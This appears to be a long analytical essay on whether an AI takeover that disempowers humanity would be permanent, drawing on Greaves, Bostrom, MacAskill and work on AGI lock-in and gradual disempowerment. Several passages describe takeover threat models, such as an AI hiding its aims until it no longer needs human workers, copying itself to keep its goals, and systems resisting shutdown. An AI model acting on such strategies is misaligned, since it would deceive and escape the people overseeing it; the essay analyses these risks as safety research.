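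It is also uncertain whether people who regained power would use it well. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity capturing any object that comes close enough. If Bostrom is right, almost any recovery would eventually be nearly complete. But people who drove out their AI rulers might end up under a human dictator who could learn what was best without caring about it.

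### A short disaster as bad as extinction

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless there is a limit to how bad a temporary loss can be. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number of people from 2200 onwards, and tortures all of them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the sadist destroys as much expected value in less than two centuries as extinction would.

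Greaves considers this case unrealistic and gives that as a reason to exclude it. The cases that worry people in practice involve losses that last for all of humanity's future, and requiring permanence keeps attention on them. On this account, permanence is a condition separate from the size of a loss, and writers add it because they believe the largest realistic losses are permanent.

Digital minds make that belief less secure. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that computers built around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then support about 10²⁵ minds at a time, a billion times as many as the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth over the next billion years. If an AI ruler ran that many miserable minds for a century and then fell, it would have done more harm than all the good people could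 do on Earth, though still far less than the good they might do across the accessible universe. A strict permanence condition would exclude this case because the AI's rule ended.

The condition is also ambiguous. Measured from today, the value the sadist destroys is lost for ever, but so is the value any past disaster destroyed, so the condition excludes nothing. Greaves's alternative is to ask, at each moment, whether most of the value from then on has been lost. By that test the sadist's damage is temporary, because in 2200 the future looks as good as it would have without the damage. But 900 million years of worthless AI rule in a billion-year future would also count as temporary, even though it would destroy 90% of the value, because none of the value in the last hundred million years would be lost.

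### A 1% chance of escape

In another of Greaves's cases, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it before humanity dies out. If "permanent" meant that recovery was impossible, this regime wouldn't qualify. Greaves concludes that shifting a lot of probability from very good futures to very bad ones can be enough for an existential catastrophe.

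If people did escape, she would call the history an existential catastrophe followed by its opposite, a eucatastrophe. This description allows both that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, given the evidence at the time, and that it turned out to be much less harmful than anyone had reason to expect.

With a higher chance of escape, the takeover would stop counting as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's formula compares the loss of expected value with what extinction would cost. Suppose that the expected future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, permanent disempowerment is worth 5, and recovery restores the full 100. If the chance of recovery is r, the expected value after the takeover is

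5 × (1 − r) + 100 × r = 5 + 95r,

and the loss is 95 × (1 − r). At a 90% threshold, the takeover counts if this loss is more than 90, which requires r to be below about 5%. At a 50% threshold, r only has to be below about 47%. With a 1% chance of escape the loss is about 94, which passes both. With a 20% chance the loss is 76, which passes only the lower threshold.

The table shows how the break-even chance changes with other assumptions. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the chance of recovery is lower than the figure shown.

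| Value if humans never recover | Value if they do | 90% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 47% |
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 100 | never counts | 38% |
| −50 (widespread misery) | 100 | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 60 (recovery with lasting damage) | 9% | 82% |

At the 90% threshold, the result depends heavily on how good the future under AI rule would be. Raising that future's value from 0 to 5 halves the break-even chance of recovery, and above 10 the takeover can't count as an existential catastrophe, however unlikely recovery is. The result at the 50% threshold is much less sensitive to this value, but it depends heavily on how complete the recovery would be.

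A 1% chance of ever escaping AI rule is very different from a 1% chance in each century. With a steady 1% chance per century, people would wait about ten thousand years on average, and over a billion years they would be practically certain to escape. The expected loss would be about 0.001% of that billion-year future. For the expected loss to reach half of it, the steady chance of escape would have to be below about one in six million per century.

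The chance probably wouldn't stay steady, though, because rulers can repair weaknesses and remove opponents. Greaves's 1% is best read as doubt about whether the regime has any weakness that people could exploit. If it has none, people won't regain control even after another million years.

### A lock-in that nobody knows about

People might also not know that they can't recover. In Greaves's case "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner core knows this. Everyone else has good reason to hope that the resistance will win within their lifetimes, and humanity might go on hoping until it dies out.

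As with gradual disempowerment, a simple expected-value definition can wrongly count discovering the loss as the catastrophe. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime can never fall. If the future is worth 5 in that case and 100 otherwise, its expected value is 90.5. When they find convincing proof of the lock-in, they revise this to about 5. A definition that treats any large downward revision as a catastrophe would count the discovery as one.

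Greaves's solution, counterfactual imaging, is to count only what the discovery would cause. This means taking each possible world in which people don't find proof and working out what would happen if they did, keeping everything earlier the same. Finding proof can't make the regime harder to overthrow, so the chance of lock-in remains 10% and the expected value remains 90.5. In most of these imagined worlds the proof is misleading, which is odd but acceptable, because the purpose is to isolate the effects of the discovery, not to work out what people should believe after making it.

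Another solution uses objective chances, which depend on what the regime can do, not on what anyone knows about it. The chance of recovery falls when the regime secures its power, and the discovery doesn't lower it further. Greaves finds this approach workable but complicated, because the chances might differ depending on whether one describes the world in terms of psychology or social science, for example. She also doubts that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would do much practical harm, because people can't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely.

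If we judge an event by the evidence people have at the time, as Greaves prefers, whether it counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how we describe it. In the example above, "a dictatorship takes over" has an expected loss of only 9.5, because people at the time think it will probably fall, while "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed" has an expected loss of 95. The same would apply to an AI takeover. Two people could therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened, because only one of them included permanence in the description.

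### A million years without power

Suppose that recovery is certain but takes a million years, and that nothing of value happens in the meantime. The loss is 0.1% if value accrues evenly over a billion-year future, but total if humanity would have lasted only a million years. In the billion-year future, AI systems would have to rule for 500 million years to reach the 50% threshold and 900 million to reach the 90% threshold.

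Value might not accrue evenly over time. If people spread to other stars and became a thousand times more numerous after the first million years, those first million years would contain only about a millionth of the total value. AI rule might also delay the human future instead of using up part of it. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies receding out of reach, if humanity started a million years late, it would lose about 0.02% of the resources it could otherwise have used.

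*Astronomical Waste* contains the best-known comparison between delay and risk. Bostrom first estimates the loss from delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has about 10¹³ stars, and he supposes that ten billion people could live around an average one. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if people could live as computer simulations. A utilitarian might conclude that nothing is more urgent than faster technological progress.

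Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of one billion years is already ten million.

He was writing about slow technological progress, but the same trade-off applies to AI rule if the future afterwards is as good as it would otherwise have been. A million years of human disempowerment would be about as bad as adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, and ten thousand years about as bad as adding a thousandth of a point.

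These are small fractions of an enormous total. With ten billion people around each star, settling the supercluster a million years later would mean about 10²⁷ fewer lives. That is a gigantic loss by any ordinary standard, and it falls far short of an existential catastrophe only because extinction would mean losing about a thousand times as many.

### What a temporary ruler could leave behind

These delay calculations all assume that people eventually get back what they lost. Suppose instead that an AI system rules for a century, sends out probes that claim 60% of the reachable galaxies for its own purposes, and then loses control of Earth. Humans regain full power over what is left, but their future is now worth 40 instead of 100. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, even though people were powerless for only a hundred years.

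A ruler could do similar damage on a smaller scale. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) quotes Bostrom's worry that a civilisation might be unable to return to present levels if it had used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals. Their depletion would matter much less if people inherited the AI systems' machines than if they had to start again with hand tools.

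An AI ruler might also change what people want. After several centuries of AI-run schools and entertainment, people might have no wish to govern themselves, and might do very little with their power when they got it back. It is harder to be confident that this would be a loss, because human values have already changed a great deal over the centuries and few people today think they should change back.

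In such cases, humans lose power only temporarily, but the definitions of existential catastrophe concern value, which is permanently lost. According to Convergence Analysis, Ord dates a catastrophe with delayed effects from the point of no return. In the probe example, that point would be when nobody could stop the probes any more, perhaps decades before the AI system fell.

Ord expects dystopias to end. Arepo quotes him as writing that humanity would then be much more likely than before to "fall down to extinction or collapse" rather than fulfil its potential. Arepo infers that most of the damage comes from premature extinction, and that people could talk about that instead of "permanent" or "unrecoverable" states.

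This works well for a poor tyranny that never leaves Earth, but not for the opening case, where AI systems command the solar system and might keep humans alive for as long as there are stars. Arepo accepts that a government that ruled the universe until its heat death would be an exception. But Arepo thinks people should discuss a future's quality separately from its length, and shouldn't use the word "existential" for a long but disappointing future.

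### Ten thousand years from the inside

Ten thousand years of AI rule would be permanent for almost everyone who lived under it, at least with lifespans like today's. If the population stayed at eight billion and each person lived for eighty years, about a trillion people would be born and die without ever having a say in how the world developed. If non-domination matters in itself, each of them has a complaint against the rulers, and freeing other people later doesn't resolve it.

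The total view counts these trillion people, but they hardly affect the result, because so many more could live afterwards. A person-affecting view may not count most of them. Bostrom notes in *Astronomical Waste* that almost anything that has a large effect on the future also changes which people are born. Most of the trillion would never have existed without the takeover, so it can't have made them worse off.

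On a strict person-affecting view, the only losses that count are those to people who were alive when the AI systems took over. Whether AI rule lasts a hundred years or a billion makes almost no difference to them, unless they live much longer than people do now or care a great deal about what happens after they die. Permanence therefore matters far less on this view than on the total view.

The share of a person's remaining life that a period of AI rule would take up depends on how long people live. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years if it went well. Forty years of AI rule would take up all of the 40 years but less than 3% of the 1,400.

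The paper adopts a person-affecting standard, which justifies a much shorter delay than the total view does for the same reduction in risk. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% of them die each year. When the risk from superintelligence is already low, cutting it by another percentage point is therefore worth a delay of only about five months, because in a longer wait more people would die of other causes than the cut would save. On the total view, the same cut was worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

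Discounting the future also makes short losses much more important. Bostrom tries an annual rate of 3%, at which each year counts for about 3% less than an equally good year just before it. If every year is equally good, the first 24 years contain about half of the future's value and the first 78 contain about 90%. A single lifetime of worthless AI rule, starting now, would therefore lose about 90% of that value. But at the same rate, extinction in a hundred years would destroy only about 5% of the future's present value. Most people who worry about the long future won't accept this, and Bostrom observed in 2003 that utilitarians usually think it wrong to discount moral goods at all.

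### Alternatives to a sharp line

Because these sums differ so much, there is no obvious point at which a long loss of power becomes permanent. Arepo recommends using categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, and not for things that differ mainly in size, like mountains and hills. Duration is clearly a difference in size. Arepo also points out that if "unrecoverable" just means that a great future has become unlikely, humanity's present risk of extinction might be high enough to put it in an unrecoverable state already.

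A sliding scale would grade each outcome by the share of value it destroys. On the earlier assumptions, a million worthless years would score 0.1% and permanent disempowerment 95%. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the danger of ignoring everything below a threshold with the example of a strong world government. Forming this government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also make every later period 5% worse. The paper divides the change in expected value into two parts:

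Change = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

Here P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if people avoid one, x marks the action and b marks what would happen without it. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the world government produces

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Someone who tried only to minimise existential risk would see the gain of 1, miss the loss of 5 and choose the government.

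The same arithmetic gives an uncomfortable result for temporary AI rule. If handing power to AI systems for ten thousand years removed a 1% risk of extinction, it would be well worth doing on the total view, because it would sacrifice at most about 0.001% of a billion-year future. But a trillion people would have no say in their future. If this is wrong, a sliding scale based only on total value can't account for why, and someone who cares about non-domination would need to give it separate weight.

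A sharp line would do little harm if hardly any cases fell near it. Bostrom has defended the concept of existential risk on the grounds that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with few in between. AI rule would then almost always either end within a few centuries or never end. That could be true if rulers who survive their early weaknesses become impossible to remove, but this prediction needs evidence. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Against Maxipok* makes the more modest defence that aiming to avoid existential catastrophe may still be a valuable rule of thumb, even if it isn't always the best policy.

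An expected-loss measure applies before anyone knows how long AI rule will last. Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI rule ends after a million years and a 1% chance that it never ends, and that powerless years are worth 5% as much as free ones. In a billion-year future, the temporary outcome contributes an expected loss of about 0.09% of the value of a fully free future. The permanent outcome contributes 0.95%, or about nine-tenths of the total expected loss. Someone who thinks AI rule would probably end can therefore still have good reason to worry mostly about the chance that it would be permanent.

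The remaining option is to give long but temporary losses their own category. Convergence Analysis' "non-existential trajectory changes" don't quite fit, because those changes are permanent. A new category might cover any period of AI rule that outlasts a human lifetime but eventually ends. A lifetime is a less arbitrary boundary than most, because if AI rule lasts longer than that, some people spend their whole lives without power. The category would keep these people from being overlooked, but it wouldn't help anyone compare a thousand years of AI rule with a million.

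Expected loss looks the most useful of the three for making decisions, because it can reflect whatever people know about how AI rule might end. But a single figure depends on contested values, such as whether to count people who would not otherwise exist. Forecasters could partly avoid this by giving separate probabilities that AI rule would last longer than a lifetime, ten thousand years and a million years. Readers could then weigh those outcomes for themselves.

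## What could make AI rule permanent, and what could reverse it

AI rule might last far longer than any human regime because it would lack the weaknesses that brought those regimes down. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian world government could survive for centuries. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last long. Hitler's Reich ended within thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao, as Caplan notes in a summary of the chapter at Econlib (2005). Such regimes pose little long-term danger if they are bound to be short-lived, but if the world was just lucky, later tyrants could learn from the mistakes of earlier ones.

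Caplan leans towards luck as the explanation for the Soviet Union's fall, and thinks the main weakness of such regimes is succession. Founders like Stalin will kill as many people as it takes to stay in power, but their heirs may not. In a 2010 Econlib post, he argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation were half-hearted communists, and that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and carried on. He had written at Econlib in 2009 that with nuclear weapons and strict internal security, communism could have lasted forever.

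A regime's heirs lose conviction partly because they can see how people live elsewhere. A later exchange in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* mentions that they notice Western prosperity. A regime could shut out foreign influences, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. A world government would remove both the rivals and the example they set.

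Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib in 2008, gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are guesses. Caplan's historical argument rests on a handful of regimes, and nobody can check what Stalin would have done if he had still ruled in 1989. The Nazi regime fell to foreign armies rather than weak heirs, but a world government would have no foreign armies to face, so that case only slightly weakens his conclusion.

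### A ruler that never needs an heir

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would solve the succession problem. They claim that institutions built on AGI could feasibly pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The philosopher William MacAskill recaps the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

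1. What an AI system knows and wants is stored as numbers, its neural weights. Computers can copy these numbers exactly and keep the copies in many places.
2. A mind that understands a goal preserves it better than a written text does. Judges today have to guess what the authors of the US Constitution would have thought of a new case. MacAskill compares a stored AI system to being able to call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them.
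3. Systems that learn on the job might gradually change their goals, but the institution can reload the original and have it check them.
4. Digital minds don't age, so the institution never needs a new generation of leaders.
5. Enough of these systems could staff the government, police and army. No soldier would refuse an order, and the same systems could stop anyone from building disloyal AI.
6. If the institution is also stronger than everyone else, no outsider can end it.

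The first step is the most secure. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an error in any given bit, and a computer compares the copies every year and repairs them by majority vote. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about a given bit about three times in a million years. With 21 copies, a file of ten trillion bits has about a four-in-a-million chance of a single lasting error in a billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A war, a hacker or a flaw in the comparison program could damage all the copies at once, which makes these more serious threats to such an institution than random errors.

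The third step looks weaker because an AI system from the first year may not be able to follow what its successors are doing a thousand years later, just as James Madison, if he could be consulted today, might struggle with a case about computer code. The institution could avoid this by never letting its systems become much more capable than the original, but that is safe only if it has no rivals.

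The argument is about whether lock-in is feasible, and doesn't show that anyone will attempt it or would succeed with the AI systems that actually get built. It could also apply to misaligned AI. In MacAskill's version, the institution's founders must first align an AI system with their constitution, but an AI system that had already taken power wouldn't need humans to align it. It would need to make sure that its copies and successors kept its goals, and the ability to copy itself exactly would give it an advantage that no human dictator has had. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

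AI rule over the whole world would therefore have none of the weaknesses in Caplan's account, because it would have no heirs who might lose conviction and no prosperous neighbour to envy. Human subjects might still remember or imagine a better life, but the regimes Caplan describes fell when their rulers lost conviction, and AI rulers may never have had any sympathy with their subjects.

### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

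The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to hold power for a million years. MacAskill describes leaders who can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years, and who use those years to become fairly sure of the next twenty, and then of the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether leaders can keep power permanently depends on how fast their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. They then have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, with the periods still doubling in length, they have about a 17% chance of lasting a million years and a 6% chance of lasting a billion. For their rule to be permanent, each longer period also has to be safer than the one before.

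MacAskill gives several reasons to expect AI rule to be permanent. New technology often causes upheaval, but this would stop once there was nothing important left to invent. Better forecasting would let rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for floods and epidemics. They could also design the minds of later generations to approve of them, so that they wouldn't need to spy on citizens to prevent rebellion.

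He also thinks "lock-in" is misleading if it means a state that nobody can leave, because rulers might be able to change everything and never want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define a feature of the world as locked in at some time if people could not have predicted its long-run outcome before then, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Under this definition, AI rulers could replace their laws every decade, and human powerlessness would still be locked in if none of the likely changes gave people any say.

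### Ways back and when they close

People would probably have their best chance of reversing AI rule at the beginning, while AI systems still need them. Mines, power stations and chip factories depend on human workers, and an AI ruler without those workers might soon lose its computers. This chance shrinks as robots take over the work, and it is close to zero once machines can build and repair each other. Many colonised peoples regained power through revolt, but a revolt against AI would also rely partly on its need for human workers. A patient AI system would have reason to wait until it no longer needed people before openly taking power, and people would then lose this chance before they tried to use it. People noticed and contained the losses of control over AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026, so those incidents are not examples of permanent AI rule, but they don't show that people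 are safe from it either.

People can negotiate a good settlement with AI rulers only while they have something to offer or withhold. The technology that could lock in AI rule might also make a settlement last. MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a treaty that binds them indefinitely if each could verify that all the military and police AI on both sides would enforce it. People could in principle make such a treaty with AI rulers, but they would have to understand the rulers' neural weights well enough to trust that the rulers would keep it. If they could do that, they might have prevented the takeover. Once people had nothing left to offer or withhold, any settlement would depend on the rulers' goodwill, unless someone had designed a system to hand power back.

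Conflict between AI systems could give people allies. This is most likely soon after a takeover, when several systems may have similar strength and none has secured its position. It becomes much less likely if one system wins or the systems agree to a treaty, and it could also become less likely if defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it. MacAskill thinks defence might have this advantage in star systems, in which case whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely. War between AI systems offers people little hope, since the winner might be no better for human freedom than the loser, and the fighting would take place where people live.

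It is harder to predict when the rulers' goals might drift. The risk per year is probably highest early on, while systems are rewriting themselves quickly and their methods of checking each other are new. It should fall as those methods improve. But small changes can add up, and colonies many light years apart can't check each other quickly, so the total chance that some part of the AI civilisation has drifted keeps growing. Most drift wouldn't help people. An AI system that began by wanting as many batteries as possible might come to want a slightly different kind of battery. For drift to restore human power, a system's goals would have to change in one particular direction, and that system would have to be strong enough to act on them.

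A natural disaster could destroy a young AI regime that had all its computers in a few places. The risk falls quickly as the AI copies itself to more places. According to MacAskill, sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy we could reach would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. No eruption or asteroid could destroy every copy spread that widely. Even in the early years, a disaster big enough to end AI rule on Earth would endanger humans at least as much as the AI.

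Contact with aliens is the one way of reversing AI rule that becomes more likely over very long periods. MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. But an AI civilisation would be in their way, and it might have had millions of years to prepare. Even if the aliens defeated it, there is little reason to expect them to put humans in charge.

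Most ways of reversing AI rule become less likely to work within decades, and those that remain rarely lead to human rule. This supports giving much more weight to the early risk that AI rule becomes permanent than to the later chance of escape. It also means that an estimate of how long an AI ruler would last is no more reliable than the estimate of how it gets through its first years.

### Permanence with nobody in charge

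In gradual disempowerment, there is no ruler trying to stop people from regaining control. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as an "effectively irreversible" drift. Nothing would physically stop people from reversing it, so "effectively irreversible" must mean that they would never manage to.

One reason AI rule could be permanent is that people might be unable to catch up economically. Suppose people and AI-run firms each have half of the economy, and the human part grows by 3% a year while the AI part grows by 30%. After fifty years, the human share is about one part in 110,000. If the human part then began growing at 30% too, its share would stop falling but wouldn't recover. This gap would persist without anyone enforcing it, and only a transfer of wealth or a collapse on the AI side would undo it.

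People might still hold the off switches. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, meaning AI that acts as a part of a larger agent and accepts correction from it, would address the problem pretty directly. Another comment in the same discussion notes that the authors of the scenario disagree. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, tests this hope by assuming that people have learned to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and do roughly what their users want. The post summarises an early draft, written under the supervision of several researchers on gradual disempowerment, and describes eight ways in which humans could still lose power for good:

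- A few people end up holding all the switches, for instance through a coup by a government that no longer needs soldiers or workers.
- The people with the switches give them up. They might believe that AI systems deserve not to be killed, want to protect their religion from their own future doubts, or fear that a rival on the board will press the button.
- Somebody eventually builds a misaligned system anyway, or competition favours systems that happen to get in the way of their own shutdown.
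- The law gives AI systems a right not to be switched off, and perhaps votes and property.
- AI systems come to dominate culture, and the culture persuades people, or the systems themselves, that humans shouldn't be in control.
- Shutting the systems down would cost too much, because food, power and medicine depend on them.
- Organisations that use the switch lose out to those that never do.
- People never become good enough at coordinating to use their switches together.

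These paths lead to different kinds of outcome. The first leaves human dictators in power, so on Bales's definition humanity would still have influence until the dictators handed it to AI systems. The third is the familiar takeover, but it happens later. The last three come closest to permanent disempowerment without a ruler, though GideonF accepts that they might not be permanent on their own. If people can still coordinate to press their switches, a world of automated firms could last any length of time without counting as permanent disempowerment.

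The obstacle to coordination is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms run entirely on AI and both owners would rather have humans back in charge. If both switch off their systems, both get what they want. But each owner does better by waiting for the other to switch off, taking over the market, and only then switching off their own system. In a repeated dilemma, the other owner could punish this in the next round, but here the owner who switched off first has gone bankrupt and can't retaliate.

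Governments often solve problems like this with a rule that binds everyone at once, and two owners with honest AI systems might be able to prove to each other that they would both switch their systems off at the same time. GideonF replies that governments are in a military and economic race of their own, and that people who profit from the existing arrangement would sabotage an agreement. That objection is plausible for the next few decades. It is harder to believe that every attempt would fail for a million years, unless something else makes reversal impossible in the meantime, such as a law, a war or one firm's final victory.

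A commenter on the post, Davidmanheim, objects that a majority of citizens already can't reliably get a company to turn off a data centre, and that this has little to do with AI. David Krueger, one of GideonF's mentors, sees gradual disempowerment as largely a continuation of such trends, but says that Duvenaud expects things to change once humans are redundant. For permanence, the important point here, as with Millidge's similar argument, is that firms and governments still need people now.

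Human disempowerment seems less likely to be permanent without a ruler than with one. A ruler looks for weaknesses and repairs them, whereas under competition a weakness may stay open for centuries because no firm profits from closing it. But people can sometimes persuade a ruler to give power back, and if no one is in charge, nobody could do so. Competition might also eventually produce a ruler, and a commenter called sfv suggests that, in the best case, this winner would then return some decisions to humans.

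### Doubts about lock-in for millions of years

History gives the most obvious reason to doubt that AI rule would be permanent. Empires, religions and constitutions have all changed or disappeared, usually within centuries, and defenders have never kept an advantage for good. Castles, for example, worked until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but not that societies have a stable state to settle into, and the case for such a state depends on technologies that nobody has built.

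Permanent rule would also require extraordinary reliability. A regime facing a constant risk of collapse would have to keep that risk below about one in 14,000 per century to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No one has observed an institution for long enough to know whether it could do that. Theoretical arguments can explain how a ruler would deal with each known danger, but they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. An AI civilisation would be a new kind of thing, so it would probably have new ways to fail.

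Even people who rely on the idea of lock-in have reservations about it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky names it as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could decide the very long-run future. He calls his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report backs it. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third, which would leave most of the spread in place in 2100. Most of that reduction comes from things other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

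These doubts count strongly against the claim that one ruler could keep one exact set of goals for millions of years, but permanent disempowerment requires much less. AI regimes could rise and fall without any of them giving power to people. A commenter on Caplan's 2005 post mentions ancient Egypt as a state of this sort that lasted for thousands of years, though its dynasties fell repeatedly and foreigners conquered it more than once. The peasants never ended up in charge. If AI regimes fell every thousand years on average, and one fall in a hundred returned power to humans, people would wait about 100,000 years on average.

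A sceptic could rightly answer that 100,000 years is short compared with a billion, provided that people survive and the AI systems haven't used up everything worth having. The pessimist then has to claim that the chance of recovery shrinks each time a regime falls, or that it was close to zero all along. That may well be true of humans whose rulers are thousands of years ahead in technology. This claim depends on how far behind people would be, so it can hold even if no regime is stable.

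Some sceptics hold that the effects of anything people do now, except causing extinction, will fade over long periods. MacAskill points out that they can't easily add AI takeover as a second exception. A takeover would probably leave a large civilisation run by AI. To claim that it made the long-term future worse, a sceptic has to predict that this civilisation would be worse than a human one and that the difference would last. A sceptic who makes both predictions about AI rule has little reason to rule out similar ones about other events, such as one country becoming dominant. Without those predictions, a sceptic can still object to the takeover because of what it does to the people who live through it, but not because of its effect on the next million years.

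## How subjugated peoples regained power, and whether AI would block those routes

The Portuguese captured Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 and held it until the Indian army drove them out in 1961. For most of that time, few people there could have had much reason to expect Portuguese rule to end. Many other conquered and enslaved peoples have regained power after long periods when their position looked hopeless, and an optimist might expect the same of humans under AI rule.

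### Four recoveries and a partial one

In 1791, enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue, a French sugar colony in the Caribbean. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon sent an army that landed in 1802 to take back control. Former slaves and yellow fever destroyed most of the army, and war with Britain kept France from sending enough reinforcements. The victors declared the colony independent as Haiti in 1804.

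Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and Polish uprisings in 1830 and 1863 failed. Poland regained full independence only after 123 years, in 1918, when revolution had brought down the Russian empire and Germany and Austria-Hungary had lost the First World War.

The largest recovery came after 1945. According to the United Nations, 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived in dependent territories when the UN was founded. More than 80 former colonies have since become independent. Seventeen territories, with fewer than two million people in total, remain on the UN's list, and Islands Business' *UN promises future without colonialism* (2026) reports that the UN is still pressing for their status to be resolved. Some colonies had been under foreign rule for centuries, so the length of a people's subjugation is weak evidence that it is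 permanent.

East Timor shows how a people can recover from a crushing defeat. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had broken the armed resistance and nearly a third of East Timor's population was dead, according to *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*. From 1988, a network of activists organised protests in East Timor, in Indonesia and abroad. In 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred protesters in the capital, Dili, and a British cameraman's film of the massacre caused outrage around the world. Indonesia's president lost power in 1998 after an economic crisis and a popular uprising. Almost 80% of East Timorese voters chose independence the next year, and the country became independent in 2002.

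Māori have recovered in a more limited sense. Their numbers fell steeply after Europeans arrived in New Zealand but have since grown far beyond the earlier level. In 1975 the government set up a tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken its 1840 treaty with them. They have regained land, money and legal standing, but they are now a minority in a country where they were once the only inhabitants.

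### The peoples who never came back

The best-known successful slave revolt in history created Haiti, whose founders were mostly of African descent. The Taíno, who lived on the island when Columbus arrived in 1492, never regained control of it. Within a few decades, disease, forced labour and violence had killed most of them, and colonists brought in enslaved Africans to do the work instead.

The Carthaginians also never regained power after Rome destroyed their city in 146 BC and sold the survivors into slavery. Mexico became independent in 1821, three hundred years after the Spanish took the Aztec capital, but the new country didn't restore the Aztec state, and many of its leaders were descended from Spanish settlers. East Timor won independence from Indonesia, but West Papuans have campaigned against Indonesian rule since 1964, and Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*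 (2008), still recorded their campaign as a failure as of 2006.

Counting only peoples who still exist makes recovery look far more common than it was. Suppose empires conquer 100 peoples, of whom 40 die out, 30 merge into the conquering population and 30 remain distinct. If 20 of those 30 regain independence, the recovery rate is 67% among peoples who still exist but 20% among all who were conquered.

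Leaving out the 40 peoples that died out is reasonable if the question is what would happen to humans who survive an AI takeover. The rate is then 20 out of 60, or 33%. The peoples who merged into the conquering population still have to count as failures, though, unless their descendants gained power within it.

The UN figures also leave out peoples such as the Cherokee, who live within an independent state, because the list covers dependent territories. A territory can leave the list by joining another state or forming a free association with one, which isn't always what people mean by regaining power.

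### What happens when people stop cooperating

The political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53% of the major nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

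Their explanation is that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers, officials and business owners are more likely to abandon a regime if its opponents aren't trying to kill them, and violence against unarmed people can turn the regime's supporters against it. Among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success.

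The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Security forces defected in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, but nonviolence did not make defections significantly more likely in the statistical test. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials or other civilians may withdraw their support even when soldiers don't. They acknowledge that their data can't include campaigns that a regime crushed before anyone noticed them, so the true success rate is probably lower.

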